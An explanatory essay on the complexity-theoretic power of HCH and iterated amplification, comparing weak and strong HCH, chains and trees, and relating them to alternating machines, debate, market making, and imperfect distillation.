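The same count applies to some trees. Ought describes a version of recursion in which workers can call further workers, up to a limit on the total number of calls. HCH is the version without the limit. If the limit is polynomial, the tree does only a polynomial amount of work, however the calls branch. The same is true if every copy asks two questions but the depth is only log₂ n, since the lowest level then has just n copies. In these cases, branching can give an answer sooner because copies in separate branches can work in parallel, but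 it doesn't let HCH solve anything outside P.

It takes both branching and depth to get further. An example is a formula whose variables are each true or false, and in which the words "for every" or "there is" introduce each variable. "For every x there is a y that differs from x" is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. "There is a y that differs from every x" is false. Computer scientists call these quantified Boolean formulas, and Hugh can evaluate them with two subquestions per copy:

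```
def is_true(formula):
    if no_variables_left(formula):
        return evaluate(formula)
    a = is_true(set_first_variable(formula, True))
    b = is_true(set_first_variable(formula, False))
    if starts_with_for_every(formula):
        return a and b
    return a or b
```

The human asks one copy about the formula with its first variable set to true, and another about the formula with it set to false. If the variable came with "for every", he answers yes only if both replies are yes. If it came with "there is", one yes is enough. When every variable has a value, each copy at the bottom evaluates the formula without asking anyone else. The tree's depth equals the number of variables, and the questions stay about as long as the formula. With 100 variables, the tree has 101 levels, counting the top one, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ copies.

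This strategy can solve every problem in PSPACE because, by a standard theorem, any such problem can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether some formula of this kind is true. The top copy translates the problem, and the tree of copies then determines whether the resulting formula is true.

Other PSPACE problems would also work. *Complexity Theory* (Obiedkov, 2025) uses Geography in a lecture on a closely related result. In this game, two players take turns moving a token along arrows between places. Nobody may return the token to a place it has visited, and a player who can't move loses. To find out whether he can win, Hugh asks, for each possible move, whether it would leave his opponent in a losing position. The game can't have more moves than there are places, so the recursion depth is polynomial.

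A tree of polynomial depth can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can evaluate the whole tree depth-first. The computer starts with the top copy. When a copy asks a question, the computer saves that copy's unfinished work and runs the copy below. Once the lower copy answers, the computer keeps the answer and deletes the rest of that copy's work. It stores only one path of copies at a time, which for the formula with 100 variables is at most 101 of the 2.5 × 10³⁰ copies. Each copy takes polynomial memory, so the total is also polynomial, though the running time may be exponential.

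### Exponential depth in a chain

Hubinger's proof that weak HCH can solve everything in PSPACE uses the chain of configurations from above, but with the common limit on messages. In his notation, Hugh receives a question of the form

p : s : L : x : R

where p is the original problem, s is the machine's state, x is the symbol under the head, and L and R are the parts of the tape to its left and right. Hugh carries out one step of the machine and asks a copy about p : s′ : L′ : x′ : R′. A machine for a PSPACE problem uses only polynomially many cells, so its configuration always fits into a message. It may run for exponentially many steps, however, and the chain needs one copy for each.

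Induction on the number of steps the machine has left shows that the answer is right. If the machine stops on the next step, Hugh sees the verdict himself. If it has i steps left, Hugh passes the copy below him a configuration with i − 1 steps left and repeats that copy's answer, so his answer is right if the copy's is. Hubinger starts the machine on a blank tape, which leaves it with no input. The top copy should instead write the input on the tape before asking its question.

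Showing that such a chain can't solve problems outside PSPACE is harder. In a chain of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, every copy except the lowest may be waiting for a reply, and a computer with polynomial memory can't save so much unfinished work. Instead, it can discard the work and redo it when needed. A small example is the chain that computes the factorial of 5, whose copies receive the numbers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

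1. The computer follows the questions from the top to the bottom. It remembers only the latest question and the number of levels it has gone down. The bottom copy answers that the factorial of 0 is 1.
2. The computer stores this reply, goes back to the top and follows the questions down again. It stops one level earlier, at the copy with the number 1, which reads the stored reply and answers 1 × 1 = 1.
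3. The computer replaces the stored reply with the new one and starts from the top again. This time it stops at the copy with the number 2, which answers 2 × 1 = 2.

It continues in this way until the top copy answers 120. It follows 15 questions instead of 5, but never stores more than one question, one reply, two counters and the work of one copy. A chain of 2¹⁰⁰ copies would take far too long to simulate, but each counter would still need only about 100 bits.

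The method relies on each copy in a chain asking its only question before it reads any replies. The questions passed down the chain therefore don't depend on the answers passed back up, so the computer can always return to a given level. In a tree, Hugh's second question may depend on the reply to his first. To return to a given level, the computer would have to store replies from earlier branches at every level, and at exponential depth there are too many levels to do this.

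A chain can thus make up for its lack of branching with depth, and at exponential depth it solves exactly the problems that a tree of polynomial depth solves. For example, it can evaluate the formula with 100 variables by going through all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in order and passing along short notes on the results so far. But this takes the chain more than 10³⁰ rounds, whereas the tree would need about 100 rounds of questions and 100 rounds of replies if all the copies on a level worked at once.

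### Exponential depth in a tree

A machine for a problem in EXP may use exponentially many cells. Its configuration is then too long for any message, so Hugh can't pass it down a chain. But a number up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about 100 binary digits, so he can still specify a single cell and a single time step, and the proofs for EXP rely on this.

The shorter of the two proofs is in a comment under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. Hugh asks whether a particular cell contains a particular symbol at a given time, or whether the head is on that cell at that time. He can answer directly for time 0, and can answer for any later time by asking a fixed number of questions about earlier times. Hubinger agreed that he had understated what amplification can do, and said he was already preparing a similar proof for publication.

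The comment's two kinds of question can be merged into one if we record the machine's state in the cell where the head stands. A cell then contains a symbol, and also the state if the head is there. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the contents of a cell depend only on what that cell and its two neighbours contained one step earlier:

```
def cell(x, t):
    if t == 0:
        return starting_contents(x)
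    left = cell(x - 1, t - 1)
    middle = cell(x, t - 1)
    right = cell(x + 1, t - 1)
    return rule(left, middle, right)
```

The final rule is a fixed table for the machine, so Hugh can apply it quickly. We can also assume that the machine returns to cell 0 before it stops and then stays there. If it always stops within T steps, the top copy asks what cell 0 contains at time T and reads the verdict from the answer. For a problem in EXP, T may be exponentially large, but it has only polynomially many digits.

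Hubinger's own proof, which Sam Eisenstat helped with, identifies cells by their distance from the head. Hugh can ask for the state and the symbol under the head at step i, or for the symbol j cells away from the head at step i. He answers the first question by asking for the state and symbol at step i − 1 and for the symbols on either side of the head at that step. He answers the second by asking for the state and symbol at step i − 1, working out which way the head moved, and then asking for the symbol in the same cell, using its distance from the head at step i − 1. The top copy can therefore ask for the machine's final state without knowing where the head is.

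The strategy as written contains a small error. For the cell that the head has just left, Hugh returns the old symbol instead of the one the machine wrote there. But he knows the machine's rules, the state it was in and the symbol it read, so he can work out the new symbol, and the result still holds.

Hubinger extended the result to two related proposals, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling. In both, the human scores the model's answers, so Hugh can score each answer by how close it is to the one he would have given with the model's help. A model that gets the best possible score then gives the same answers as one that imitates him.

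One commenter found these proofs less convincing than an earlier proof about AI debate, because they simulate Turing machines, which nobody expects the proposals to do in practice. That seems fair, but the table is interesting even without Turing machines, because long games lead to the same kind of tree. One example is chess on an n-by-n board, with no rule that cuts games short. To decide whether White can force a win from a given position within k moves, Hugh asks whether White can force a win within k − 1 moves from each position that a legal move leads to. Both the position and k are short to write down, even if k is exponentially large. This is the Geography strategy with a counter added, because positions in chess can repeat.

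There is also an upper limit on what an exponential tree can compute. With three subquestions per copy and 2ⁿ levels of calls, the lowest level holds 3 to the power 2ⁿ copies, too many for a computer to visit in exponential time. But there are only exponentially many different questions of at most p(n) characters, so most copies have the same question as another copy, and the computer can make a table with one row for each different question.

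At first no row has an answer. The computer makes repeated passes through the table. For each unanswered question, it runs Hugh's program and looks up the replies to his subquestions in the table. If a reply is missing, it moves on to the next row. Questions that Hugh can answer alone are answered in the first pass. Because the recursion ends, every later pass fills in at least one more row until the top question has its answer. With N rows, this takes at most N passes, or N² row visits. N is exponential and so is N², so a tree of exponential depth can't solve anything outside EXP.

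### Eight steps of a machine

A small example shows how much work is repeated. Suppose Hugh wants to know what cell 0 contains at time 8. He asks about cells −1, 0 and 1 at time 7, and each of the three copies asks about three cells at time 6. All three ask about cell 0, so three copies do the same work. Eventually, 1,107 copies are asked what cell 0 contained at time 0.

| Time | Calls | Different questions |
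|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 |
| 3 | 243 | 11 |
| 2 | 729 | 13 |
| 1 | 2,187 | 15 |
| 0 | 6,561 | 17 |
| **Total** | **9,841** | **81** |

The number of calls triples with each step back in time, but the range of cells grows by only one on each side. For T steps, there are (3ᵀ⁺¹ − 1)/2 calls but only (T + 1)² distinct questions. At 100 steps, that is about 7.7 × 10⁴⁷ calls and 10,201 questions. A model that imitates Hugh only has to answer the distinct questions correctly, however many times copies would ask each one.

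A chain could do the same computation with nine copies instead of 9,841. Hugh could put his three questions into one message and ask a single copy what cells −1, 0 and 1 contain at time 7. That copy would ask the next one about five cells at time 6, and so on down to 17 cells at time 0. A chain can compute Fibonacci numbers in the same way if each call returns two numbers.

The trick works for eight steps. But the message covers two more cells at every level, so after T steps it covers 2T + 1 cells. If T is exponential, the message exceeds the limit long before the chain reaches time 0. With a tree, each message can cover just one cell, and the number of copies grows instead.

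### The alternation theorem

Complexity theorists studied a process very similar to weak HCH long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes machines that can split into several independent machines at any step. Each new machine runs to the end, returns yes or no to its parent and stops. In some states the parent returns yes only if all of its children do, and in others it returns yes if at least one does. These two kinds of state correspond to "for every" and "there is" in the formulas above, and alternating machines are named for switching between them.

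Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that those with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXP. An alternating machine with only logarithmic memory, which is enough to store a few positions in its input, can solve every problem in P. In general, letting a machine split moves it up one level in the sequence L, P, PSPACE, EXP.

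Time here means the length of a single path, not the combined work of all the machines. Goldberg (2022), in *PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, defines a time limit of T(n) as the condition that every computation halts within T(n) steps. The time of an alternating machine therefore corresponds to the depth of an HCH tree, while its memory corresponds to what one copy can hold, including its messages. If the machine never splits, it is an ordinary machine, and it corresponds to a chain. This accounts for the whole table:

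| Form of weak HCH | Corresponding machine | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, polynomial depth | Ordinary, polynomial time | P |
| Chain, exponential depth | Ordinary, polynomial memory | PSPACE |
| Tree, polynomial depth | Alternating, polynomial time | PSPACE |
| Tree, exponential depth | Alternating, polynomial memory | EXP |

The correspondence is imperfect because Hugh can do more with a reply than an alternating machine can. He receives text instead of a yes or no, can process several replies with any program he likes, and can read one reply before deciding on his next question. An alternating machine gets the same effect by guessing and checking. Suppose Hugh asks what 50 × 5019 is. The machine splits into one machine for each possible reply, and at least one must succeed. Each of these splits into two more, and both must succeed. One continues Hugh's work as if the guess were right,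 while the other checks the guess. Only the machine that guessed 250,950 can pass the check. The extra splitting adds only a polynomial amount to path length and memory, so the classes stay the same.

*Alternation* proves the EXP result using the cell proof in this guess-and-check form. To confirm that a cell contains a given symbol at time t, the machine guesses four symbols from time t − 1, rejects the guess if the rule wouldn't produce the given symbol from them, and then splits to check each of the four. It guesses four symbols instead of three because Chandra and colleagues write the state as a separate symbol on the tape, next to the cell under the head, which widens the region that can affect a given position.

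Their upper bounds use the methods described above, with one improvement. For polynomial time, they store only the current configuration and its position in the tree, written as a list of which branch to take at each level. They don't need to save the unfinished work of every machine on the path, because a computer can work it out from what is stored.

They also connect their result to the parallel computation thesis, which says that the time a parallel computer needs for a problem and the memory an ordinary computer needs for it differ by at most a polynomial. A tree of polynomial depth fits the thesis, since it finishes in polynomial time if all the copies on a level work at once, and an ordinary computer can simulate it in polynomial memory. They conclude that alternating machines are, up to a polynomial, among the most powerful kinds of parallel machine. If so, no better way of organising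 copies in parallel would get Hugh beyond PSPACE in polynomial time.

### Which gains are certain

Branching takes weak HCH from P to PSPACE at polynomial depth and from PSPACE to EXP at exponential depth. Nearly all complexity theorists expect both gains to be real, but no one has proved either.

Branching must still add something at polynomial depth, exponential depth, or both, because P and EXP differ and PSPACE can't equal both. If P equals PSPACE, branching adds nothing at polynomial depth but must add something at exponential depth, and the reverse holds if PSPACE equals EXP. By the same argument, greater depth must add something to chains, trees, or both, since it takes a chain from P to PSPACE and a tree from PSPACE to EXP.

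Branching and greater depth together provably let weak HCH solve more problems, some of them quite natural. Chandra and colleagues mention results by Stockmeyer and Chandra, and by Kasai, Adachi and Iwata, showing that for certain two-player games, any program that determines who can win must take exponential time. No chain of polynomial depth can solve such a game for boards of every size, whatever strategy Hugh uses. A tree of exponential depth can, by asking about each legal move in turn. It is unknown whether an exponentially deep chain could too, because a proof that it couldn't would separate PSPACE from EXP.

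## What do pointers add, and does branching still matter with them?

With pointers, HCH can solve every problem in R, and a chain of copies is enough. Branching doesn't let HCH solve any more problems, but it still matters when depth or time is limited.

### One machine step per copy

A chain in weak HCH can run a Turing machine only while the tape fits in a message. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* avoids this limit by using pointers to represent the tape. Hugh receives the machine's state, the symbol under the head and two pointers, [left] and [right]. Each pointer opens to a message that contains the nearest symbol on that side and a pointer to the rest.

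Suppose the tape reads 1 0 1, the head is on the 0, and the machine's rule is to write a 1 and move right. Hugh writes a new message, "1, then [left]", which becomes the left side of the next configuration. He opens [right] and finds "1, then [nothing]". So the head is now on a 1, with nothing to its right, and he asks one copy to continue from there. He has read one symbol and written one, and a tape of a billion cells would have given him no more work. As a program, the strategy is:

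```
def run(state, symbol, left, right):
    if has_stopped(state):
        return verdict(state)
    state, written, move = rule(state, symbol)
    if move == "right":
        return run(state, first(right), join(written, left), rest(right))
    return run(state, first(left), rest(left), join(written, right))
```

If a list is empty, `first` returns a blank symbol, so the machine can move onto unused tape. The answer is right for the same reason as in weak HCH.

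Hubinger describes the two sides of the tape as doubly linked lists, in which neighbouring cells point to each other. Such lists are hard to build from messages that never change, because one of two neighbouring messages has to be written first, and it can't contain a pointer to a message that doesn't exist yet. Two one-way lists that meet at the head are enough for the machine, though.

The chain can be as long as the machine's run. The exponential limit on depth in weak HCH doesn't apply here, because two copies can both read "state 3, symbol 1, #1, #2" and still have different questions when the labels stand for different tapes.

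Ought makes the same claim for iteration with pointers as for recursion with pointers, and sketches two ways to show it. One is to write an interpreter for the programming language Scheme on top of the system. The other is to have each worker carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, which reads the program to run from its tape. The second approach requires less of Hugh than Hubinger's strategy, because he follows one small, fixed table of rules instead of a different table for every problem.

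### Why strong HCH can't go beyond R

Hubinger proved that strong HCH can solve every problem in R, but not that it can solve only those problems. The second claim also holds if the recursion always ends. Each copy follows an ordinary program and asks finitely many questions, and no chain of copies goes on forever, so the total number of copies is finite. A computer with enough memory can therefore run them all and store every message. Follow-up dialogue doesn't change this, because the computer can also save a copy's state and resume it later.

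Without that condition, the definition of HCH can describe something no computer could implement. Suppose Hugh is asked how many steps a program will take before it stops. If it has already stopped, he answers "0". Otherwise, he asks the same question about the program's next configuration. If the reply is a number, he answers "1 more than [reply]", and if not, he answers "never".

If a program runs forever, no copy can answer first, yet the equation M\*(q) = H(q, M\*) still has exactly one solution. If the answer were 3, the answers for the next three configurations would be 2, 1 and 0. But Hugh answers "0" only when the program has stopped, and this one never does. The same reasoning excludes every other number, so the answer must be "never". The equation therefore defines a machine that can decide whether any given program stops, which is a problem outside R. Running the process would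 not produce the answer "never", because the copies would keep asking each other forever.

### What branching still does

A chain already reaches R, and a tree can't go beyond it. With a limit on depth, however, the tree is more powerful. Hugh can ask one copy to run the machine for half the required steps, receive a pointer to the resulting configuration, and give that pointer to a second copy for the other half:

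```
def run_for(k, configuration):
    if k == 0:
        return next_step(configuration)
    halfway = run_for(k - 1, configuration)
    return run_for(k - 1, halfway)
```

This runs the machine for 2ᵏ steps, so 100 levels of calls are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If the machine stops early, `next_step` leaves the configuration unchanged. Weak HCH can't use this strategy for every problem in EXP, because the halfway configuration may fill exponentially many cells and a copy would have to write them all out.

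With pointers, a tree of polynomial depth can solve everything in EXP. It can't solve anything beyond EXP, since it contains at most exponentially many copies, each working for polynomial time. A chain of polynomial depth does only polynomial work in total, with or without pointers, so it can still solve only the problems in P.

At exponential depth, a chain has one copy for each of exponentially many machine steps, so it reaches EXP. A tree can use the halving strategy with an exponentially large k, so it reaches 2-EXP, the class of problems that some program solves in 2 to the power 2^p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial. Again, counting the copies shows that neither can do more.

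| Depth | Weak, chain | Weak, tree | Strong, chain | Strong, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Polynomial** | P | PSPACE | P | EXP |
| **Exponential** | PSPACE | EXP | EXP | 2-EXP |
| **No limit, but the recursion ends** | PSPACE | EXP | R | R |

Nobody has proved that branching helps in weak HCH at either polynomial or exponential depth. In strong HCH, branching provably helps at both depths, because P differs from EXP and EXP differs from 2-EXP. The same argument, about a program that receives its own text, proves both differences.

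A shallow tree can still take a long time to finish. In the halving strategy, the second copy can't start until the first has finished, so the 2¹⁰⁰ machine steps still happen one after another. If the whole tree has to finish in polynomial time, with any number of copies working at once, it solves exactly the problems in PSPACE, with or without pointers. A computer with polynomial memory can work out what any copy sees at any moment by recomputing the earlier moments it depends on, instead of storing the huge messages.

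Branching can save a lot of time when adding up a million numbers. If each copy in the chain from the earlier example took its full hour to add one number, Hugh would wait about 114 years.

He can instead ask one copy to total the left half and another to total the right half, and each copy can split its half the same way. This takes 1,999,999 copies, nearly twice as many as the chain, but no path is longer than 21 copies, so the answer arrives within 21 hours. Every copy has to send both questions before it waits for a reply. If it waits for the first total before asking for the second, the copies work one at a time and the job could take 228 years.

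The list also has to be in the right form. Halving is easy if it reads "[left half] followed by [right half]", as in the sorting example. If it reads "first number, then [rest]", the only way to reach the last number is through the other 999,999, and no amount of branching will shorten that. (A copy could add a few hundred numbers in its hour, which would make both methods faster, but the walk through the list would still take thousands of hours.)

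### What the proof assumes about pointers

Strong HCH adds dialogue and pointers, but Hubinger's proof of the result for R needs only pointers to text. It uses no follow-up questions and no pointers to copies. Dialogue may still matter for real people, who often understand more than they write down.

Those pointers have to be reliable. A copy simulating a machine in a chain sees the whole tape in weak HCH, but in strong HCH it sees one or two cells and trusts that the others are as earlier copies left them. Changing a single distant symbol could flip the final verdict, even if every copy applied the rules correctly. The proof therefore assumes that nobody can tamper with a message once it exists.

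Something also has to store the messages, and a long run can create an unlimited number of them. If each had a permanent serial number, the numbers would eventually be too long for Hugh to read. So he has to see short labels like #1 and #2, which apply only within his task, while the storage system keeps track of the real addresses. No computer has unlimited memory, so R is an idealisation here, just as it is when we say that a laptop can run any program.

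The assumption about the model is at least as demanding. The right answer to "state 3, symbol 1, #1, #2" depends on the entire tape, so a model given only those words can't determine it. Hubinger's M accepts inputs of any size, including everything behind the pointers. Although Hugh needs to look at very little, the trained model that replaces the copies below him has to take all of that input into account.

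Finally, the proof applies to problems for which a program exists, and Hugh has to have that program. Nobody has a program, for example, that can determine from a person's circumstances whether she should have laser eye surgery.

### How debate and market making compare

Researchers have found similar results for other proposals in which a human supervises more capable models. In debate, two models argue for different answers in short statements and a human picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. This raises debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in exponential time if given the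 right hint. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger proposed training one model to predict what a human will conclude and another to find arguments that change the prediction. This method reaches EXP without pointers and R with them.

Cross-examination serves a similar purpose to a pointer. A debater who might be questioned about any part of a huge argument, without knowing what her other copies have said, has to settle on the whole argument in advance. The judge then sees only the part in dispute. Cross-examination was developed because, in debates between people about physics puzzles, the dishonest debater kept reinterpreting vague claims to suit the latest objection.

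Hubinger's updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) puts weak HCH at the same level as market making without pointers, and strong HCH at the top alongside market making with pointers. His first list had weak HCH one complexity class lower. His proofs show only what each proposal can do at a minimum, so the list isn't quite a ranking.

### Does it matter that a human isn't a program?

All these results replace the human with a program. We can ask a real person for her judgement, but we can't write down a formula that produces it. *Epistemology of HCH* suggests that, as a model of computation, HCH is really "OCO", or Oracles Consulting OCO. In complexity theory, an **oracle** is a black box that answers questions in one step. We can use its answers in a proof, but we can't assume anything about how it produces them.

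A proof **relativises** if it still works when everyone in it can consult the same oracle. Irving argues that the analogy between AI training and these proofs is interesting only if the proofs relativise. A proof that doesn't may depend on inspecting inner workings that nobody can inspect in a real person.

One of the best-known theorems in the field fails this test. Under the theorem, a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, and even a lying prover has only a tiny chance of convincing it of a wrong one. If that carried over to human judges, debate wouldn't need a second debater. But the proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The checker then tests the prover's claims at random values, such as x = 5.

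Suppose the formula includes the question "Would Hugh accept the risks of surgery if x is true?" Hugh can answer this for x = 1 and x = 0, but there is no sensible answer for x = 5. The theorem itself can fail, not just this proof of it. If both sides can consult an oracle that gives random answers, the theorem is false with probability one.

The proof for debate still works. It uses a formula with "there is" and "for every" in front of its variables, as in the previous section. One debater chooses values for the "there is" variables, the other chooses values for the "for every" variables, and the judge checks the result. By then every variable is true or false, so the judge can ask Hugh about any part that depends on his opinion.

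We can test the simulation proofs for HCH by letting the Turing machine pause at certain steps to get Hugh's judgement of a text on its tape. In the weak chain, the message contains the text, so the copy at that step reads it, gives its judgement and continues. In strong HCH, the copy has to follow pointers to read the text, which works as long as the text is short enough.

The cell-by-cell proof that weak HCH reaches EXP needs a small fix. Normally the contents of a cell depend on three cells one step earlier, but after a judgement they may depend on the whole text. The copy can then ask one question about each cell of the text and judge the text itself. This also requires the text to have polynomial length, or there would be too many questions to ask. That limit seems reasonable, since Hugh couldn't judge a longer text by himself. Judging a text as long as a whole library would take many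 copies, so it would no longer be a single oracle call.

The upper limits also hold. They rely on running Hugh's program for each copy, which a computer that can query the oracle can do without a description of how Hugh reaches his judgements. So every entry in the table above still holds when judgements of short texts are allowed.

Passing the test doesn't make the proofs realistic. Unlike an oracle, which gives the same answer every time, a person may change her mind or misread the question. Replacing Hugh with a black box also leaves open whether he is cooperative and reasonable. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that defining those words exactly may be as hard as defining good judgement.

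Irving suspects that R is the wrong result for market making once practical obstacles are considered, such as the limited data humans can provide, though he has no formal model of this. The same suspicion seems fair for strong HCH, which reaches R by the same step-by-step simulation. Irving still thinks the classes are worth comparing, because people make mistakes when they supervise AI systems, and he expects a method that reaches a higher class to help them more, other things being equal, in noticing what has gone wrong.

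## How much of HCH can training by amplification reach?

With perfect distillation, each round of training adds one level of recursion. After a hundred rounds, a chain does the work of about a hundred people, while a tree in which each copy asks two questions does the work of more than 10³⁰. Distillation is imperfect in practice, and strong HCH makes it harder because the model has to learn more than how to turn a short question into a short answer.

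### One level per round

We can count levels of HCH by cutting it off at a fixed depth. Let HCH(0) be Hugh without a machine, and let HCH(k+1) be Hugh with HCH(k) on his desk. An induction shows that each model A(k) from iterated amplification matches HCH(k).

The developer trains A(0) to answer as Hugh does alone, so A(0) is the same as HCH(0). Suppose that A(k) answers every question as HCH(k) would. In the next round Hugh consults A(k) and reads the same answers HCH(k) would give, so he answers as HCH(k+1), and perfect distillation copies his answers into A(k+1). After k rounds the model is therefore HCH with k levels below the top. If a question never leads more than k levels down, the cutoff doesn't change the answer, so A(k) gives the full HCH answer.

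In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Rafael Harth illustrates the same process step by step. He also tried to write it as a formula in a comment under Christiano's original post. In his version, each model predicts the previous model's output, so every model would just reproduce A(0). Each model instead has to predict Hugh's output when he consults the previous model, because Hugh's extra hour adds a level.

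The amount of work grows linearly with the number of rounds in a chain, but exponentially in a tree. After k rounds, a chain represents k + 1 copies of Hugh, while the lowest level alone of a tree with branching factor b has b^k copies.

| Rounds | Chain | Tree, two questions each | Tree, ten questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 63 | 111,111 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,047 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
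| 99 | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.1 × 10⁹⁹ |

In any round, Hugh produces one training answer by working for at most his hour and calling the current model b times, so the developer doesn't have to run all these copies.

Rohin Shah has used the third column to argue that a tree of 10³⁰ people is a less absurd target than it sounds, because perfect distillation would get there in 99 rounds. He guessed that imperfect distillation might take something like 100 times as many rounds, which he still found reasonable. A chain trained for that many rounds, about 10,000, would contain the work of about 10,000 people, or a little over a year of thinking at an hour each.

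Branching matters more for training by amplification than for the HCH ideal. A chain can often make up for its lack of branching with exponential depth, but each round of training adds only one level, so this takes exponentially many rounds. With polynomially many rounds, a chain stays within P, while a tree reaches PSPACE in weak HCH and EXP in strong HCH.

Training gains one level per round if the model copies perfectly, but a real model could do better or worse. If A(50) has learned the rule behind its training answers, it may also correctly answer questions that would take a chain of 1,000. Christiano expected the pace to depend mostly on how fast the underlying machine learning system can pick up new things, and less on how efficiently Hugh splits up the work.

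### Applying a permutation 1,024 times

A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of objects. Take this one, on the numbers from 1 to 7:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Hugh wants to know where the number 1 ends up if he applies the rule 1,024 times. To keep the comparison fair, suppose that no copy has time to look at the table more than once. (OpenAI used a task of this kind in its 2018 amplification experiments.) A chain can do it in single steps:

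```
def after(n, x):
    if n == 0:
        return x
    return after(n - 1, table[x])
```

Each copy looks up one number and asks another copy to finish. The chain has 1,024 levels below the top, so training it takes 1,024 rounds. A tree can halve the number of steps at each level instead:

```
def after(n, x):
    if n == 1:
        return table[x]
    halfway = after(n // 2, x)
    return after(n // 2, halfway)
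```

Since 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, the tree has ten levels below the top, and ten rounds of training are enough.

A(0) can apply the rule once. In round 1, Hugh wants to apply it twice, so he asks A(0) where 1 goes and gets 4, then asks where 4 goes and gets 2. A(1) learns that two applications take 1 to 2. In round 2, Hugh asks A(1) for two applications starting from 1, which gives 2, and for two more starting from 2, which gives 5. A(2) can now apply the rule four times at once. In round 10, Hugh asks A(9) for 512 applications starting from 1 and gets 4, then asks for another 512 starting from 4 and gets 2, which is the answer.

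Hugh makes two calls in every round, however many steps the question covers. For 1,024 steps, a tree of real copies of him would contain 2,047 people, 1,024 of whom would look up a number at the bottom. Training never runs that tree. When Hugh asks for the first 512 steps, A(9) answers at once, because earlier rounds have already trained the model to do the work of the whole tree below that question. He still needs the first answer before he can ask the second question, but he waits for one model call instead of 512 people in a row.

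A chain doesn't always need 1,024 levels. If each copy had time for seven lookups, it could write a new table that applies the rule twice, then ask one other copy to apply that table 512 times. That chain has only ten levels, but it works because the table is short enough to rewrite. If the rule covered a trillion numbers, no copy could write out the new table. Hugh could still ask where one number ends up, but he would need the tree. The chain that passes several tape cells in one message has the same problem once the message gets too long.

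### A table that has to generalise

The proof that weak HCH can't go beyond EXP uses a table with one row for each different question, so a computer works out each answer once and then looks it up. Distillation serves the same purpose as the table. For the permutation above, there are only 77 different questions, one for each combination of seven starting numbers and eleven jump lengths from 1 to 1,024. A model that answers all 77 correctly can replace every copy in the tree.

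For most tasks, though, nobody could fill in the whole table. There are about 2.8 × 10⁴² strings of 30 letters, and a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store an answer for each string. The developer collects Hugh's answers for a tiny sample of rows and relies on the model to find a pattern that covers the rest. Distillation can't compress the answers into a model unless they follow a pattern that the model can compute quickly.

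Harth points out that HCH could play perfect chess, because its copies could together explore every possible continuation, but a model trained by amplification can't. In each distillation step, the new model has to reproduce a slower system's answers in far less time, which it can do only where a faster method exists. The permutation has such a shortcut. Its seven numbers form a single loop, so 1,024 steps have the same effect as 2, and either Hugh or the model might notice this. If the rule were a scrambling function for which nobody knows a shortcut, A(10) might have to do 1,024 steps of work in one answer and A(100) more than 10³⁰. At some round the model would no longer be able to reproduce the slower system's answers.

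A second difference is that the table shows which rows are empty, while a model trained to answer every question will usually return an answer even if it has learned nothing about that question.

This can go wrong even with the permutation. Suppose users only ask about the number 1, and the developer trains only on questions that start from 1. In round 1 Hugh's second question starts from 4, which A(0) has never seen. The training questions therefore have to include what Hugh asks the model as well as what users ask Hugh, and his questions may change as the models improve. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* avoids the problem in its proofs by drawing training questions from a distribution that gives every possible question some chance of appearing. A model with a perfect score on that distribution must answer every question correctly. A developer with a finite sample has no such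 guarantee, and an unusual question may have so little weight that a wrong answer to it hardly affects the score.

One possible remedy is for the model to abstain when it can't predict what Hugh would do. Stuhlmüller's group at Ought planned to automate its human workers in stages, first by reusing stored decisions exactly and later by predicting new ones. Stuhlmüller warned in 2018 that a predictor that was falsely confident even occasionally could set off a sequence of inappropriate actions. Ought tried to build well-calibrated predictors in a separate project and found it hard to predict people's responses at all. Today's models would presumably predict them much better, but a model that predicts better won't necessarily abstain when it should.

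Stuhlmüller also explained why storing or automating individual decisions isn't enough. If a task needs 10³⁰ decisions and software takes over 90% of them, people still have to make 10²⁹. The model has to replace whole subtrees, as A(9) does when it answers for 512 steps at once.

If A(9) has one of the 77 rows wrong, it gets that row wrong every time Hugh asks, whereas independent people might not all make the same mistake. Asking again therefore doesn't help, and later rounds may build on the mistake.

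### When would the rounds keep helping?

Amplification should make the system more capable, and distillation usually makes it somewhat less so. The system makes progress only if the gain is larger than the loss. Harth's guide illustrates this with performance scores that rise in every full round, but he made up the numbers to show the hoped-for result.

Christiano argued in 2017 that the rounds needn't get stuck. He assumed that for every level of capability short of the maximum, amplification can lift some weaker agent above that level. He also assumed that amplifying a better agent never gives a worse result, and that distillation loses nothing except what the learning algorithm can't learn.

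Under these assumptions, the models cannot level off below what the algorithm could learn. If they did, then by the first assumption some agent below that plateau would rise above it when amplified. The models get arbitrarily close to the plateau, so one of them would eventually be at least as good as that agent. Amplification would then lift this model above the plateau as well, and distillation would keep it there, which contradicts the models having levelled off.

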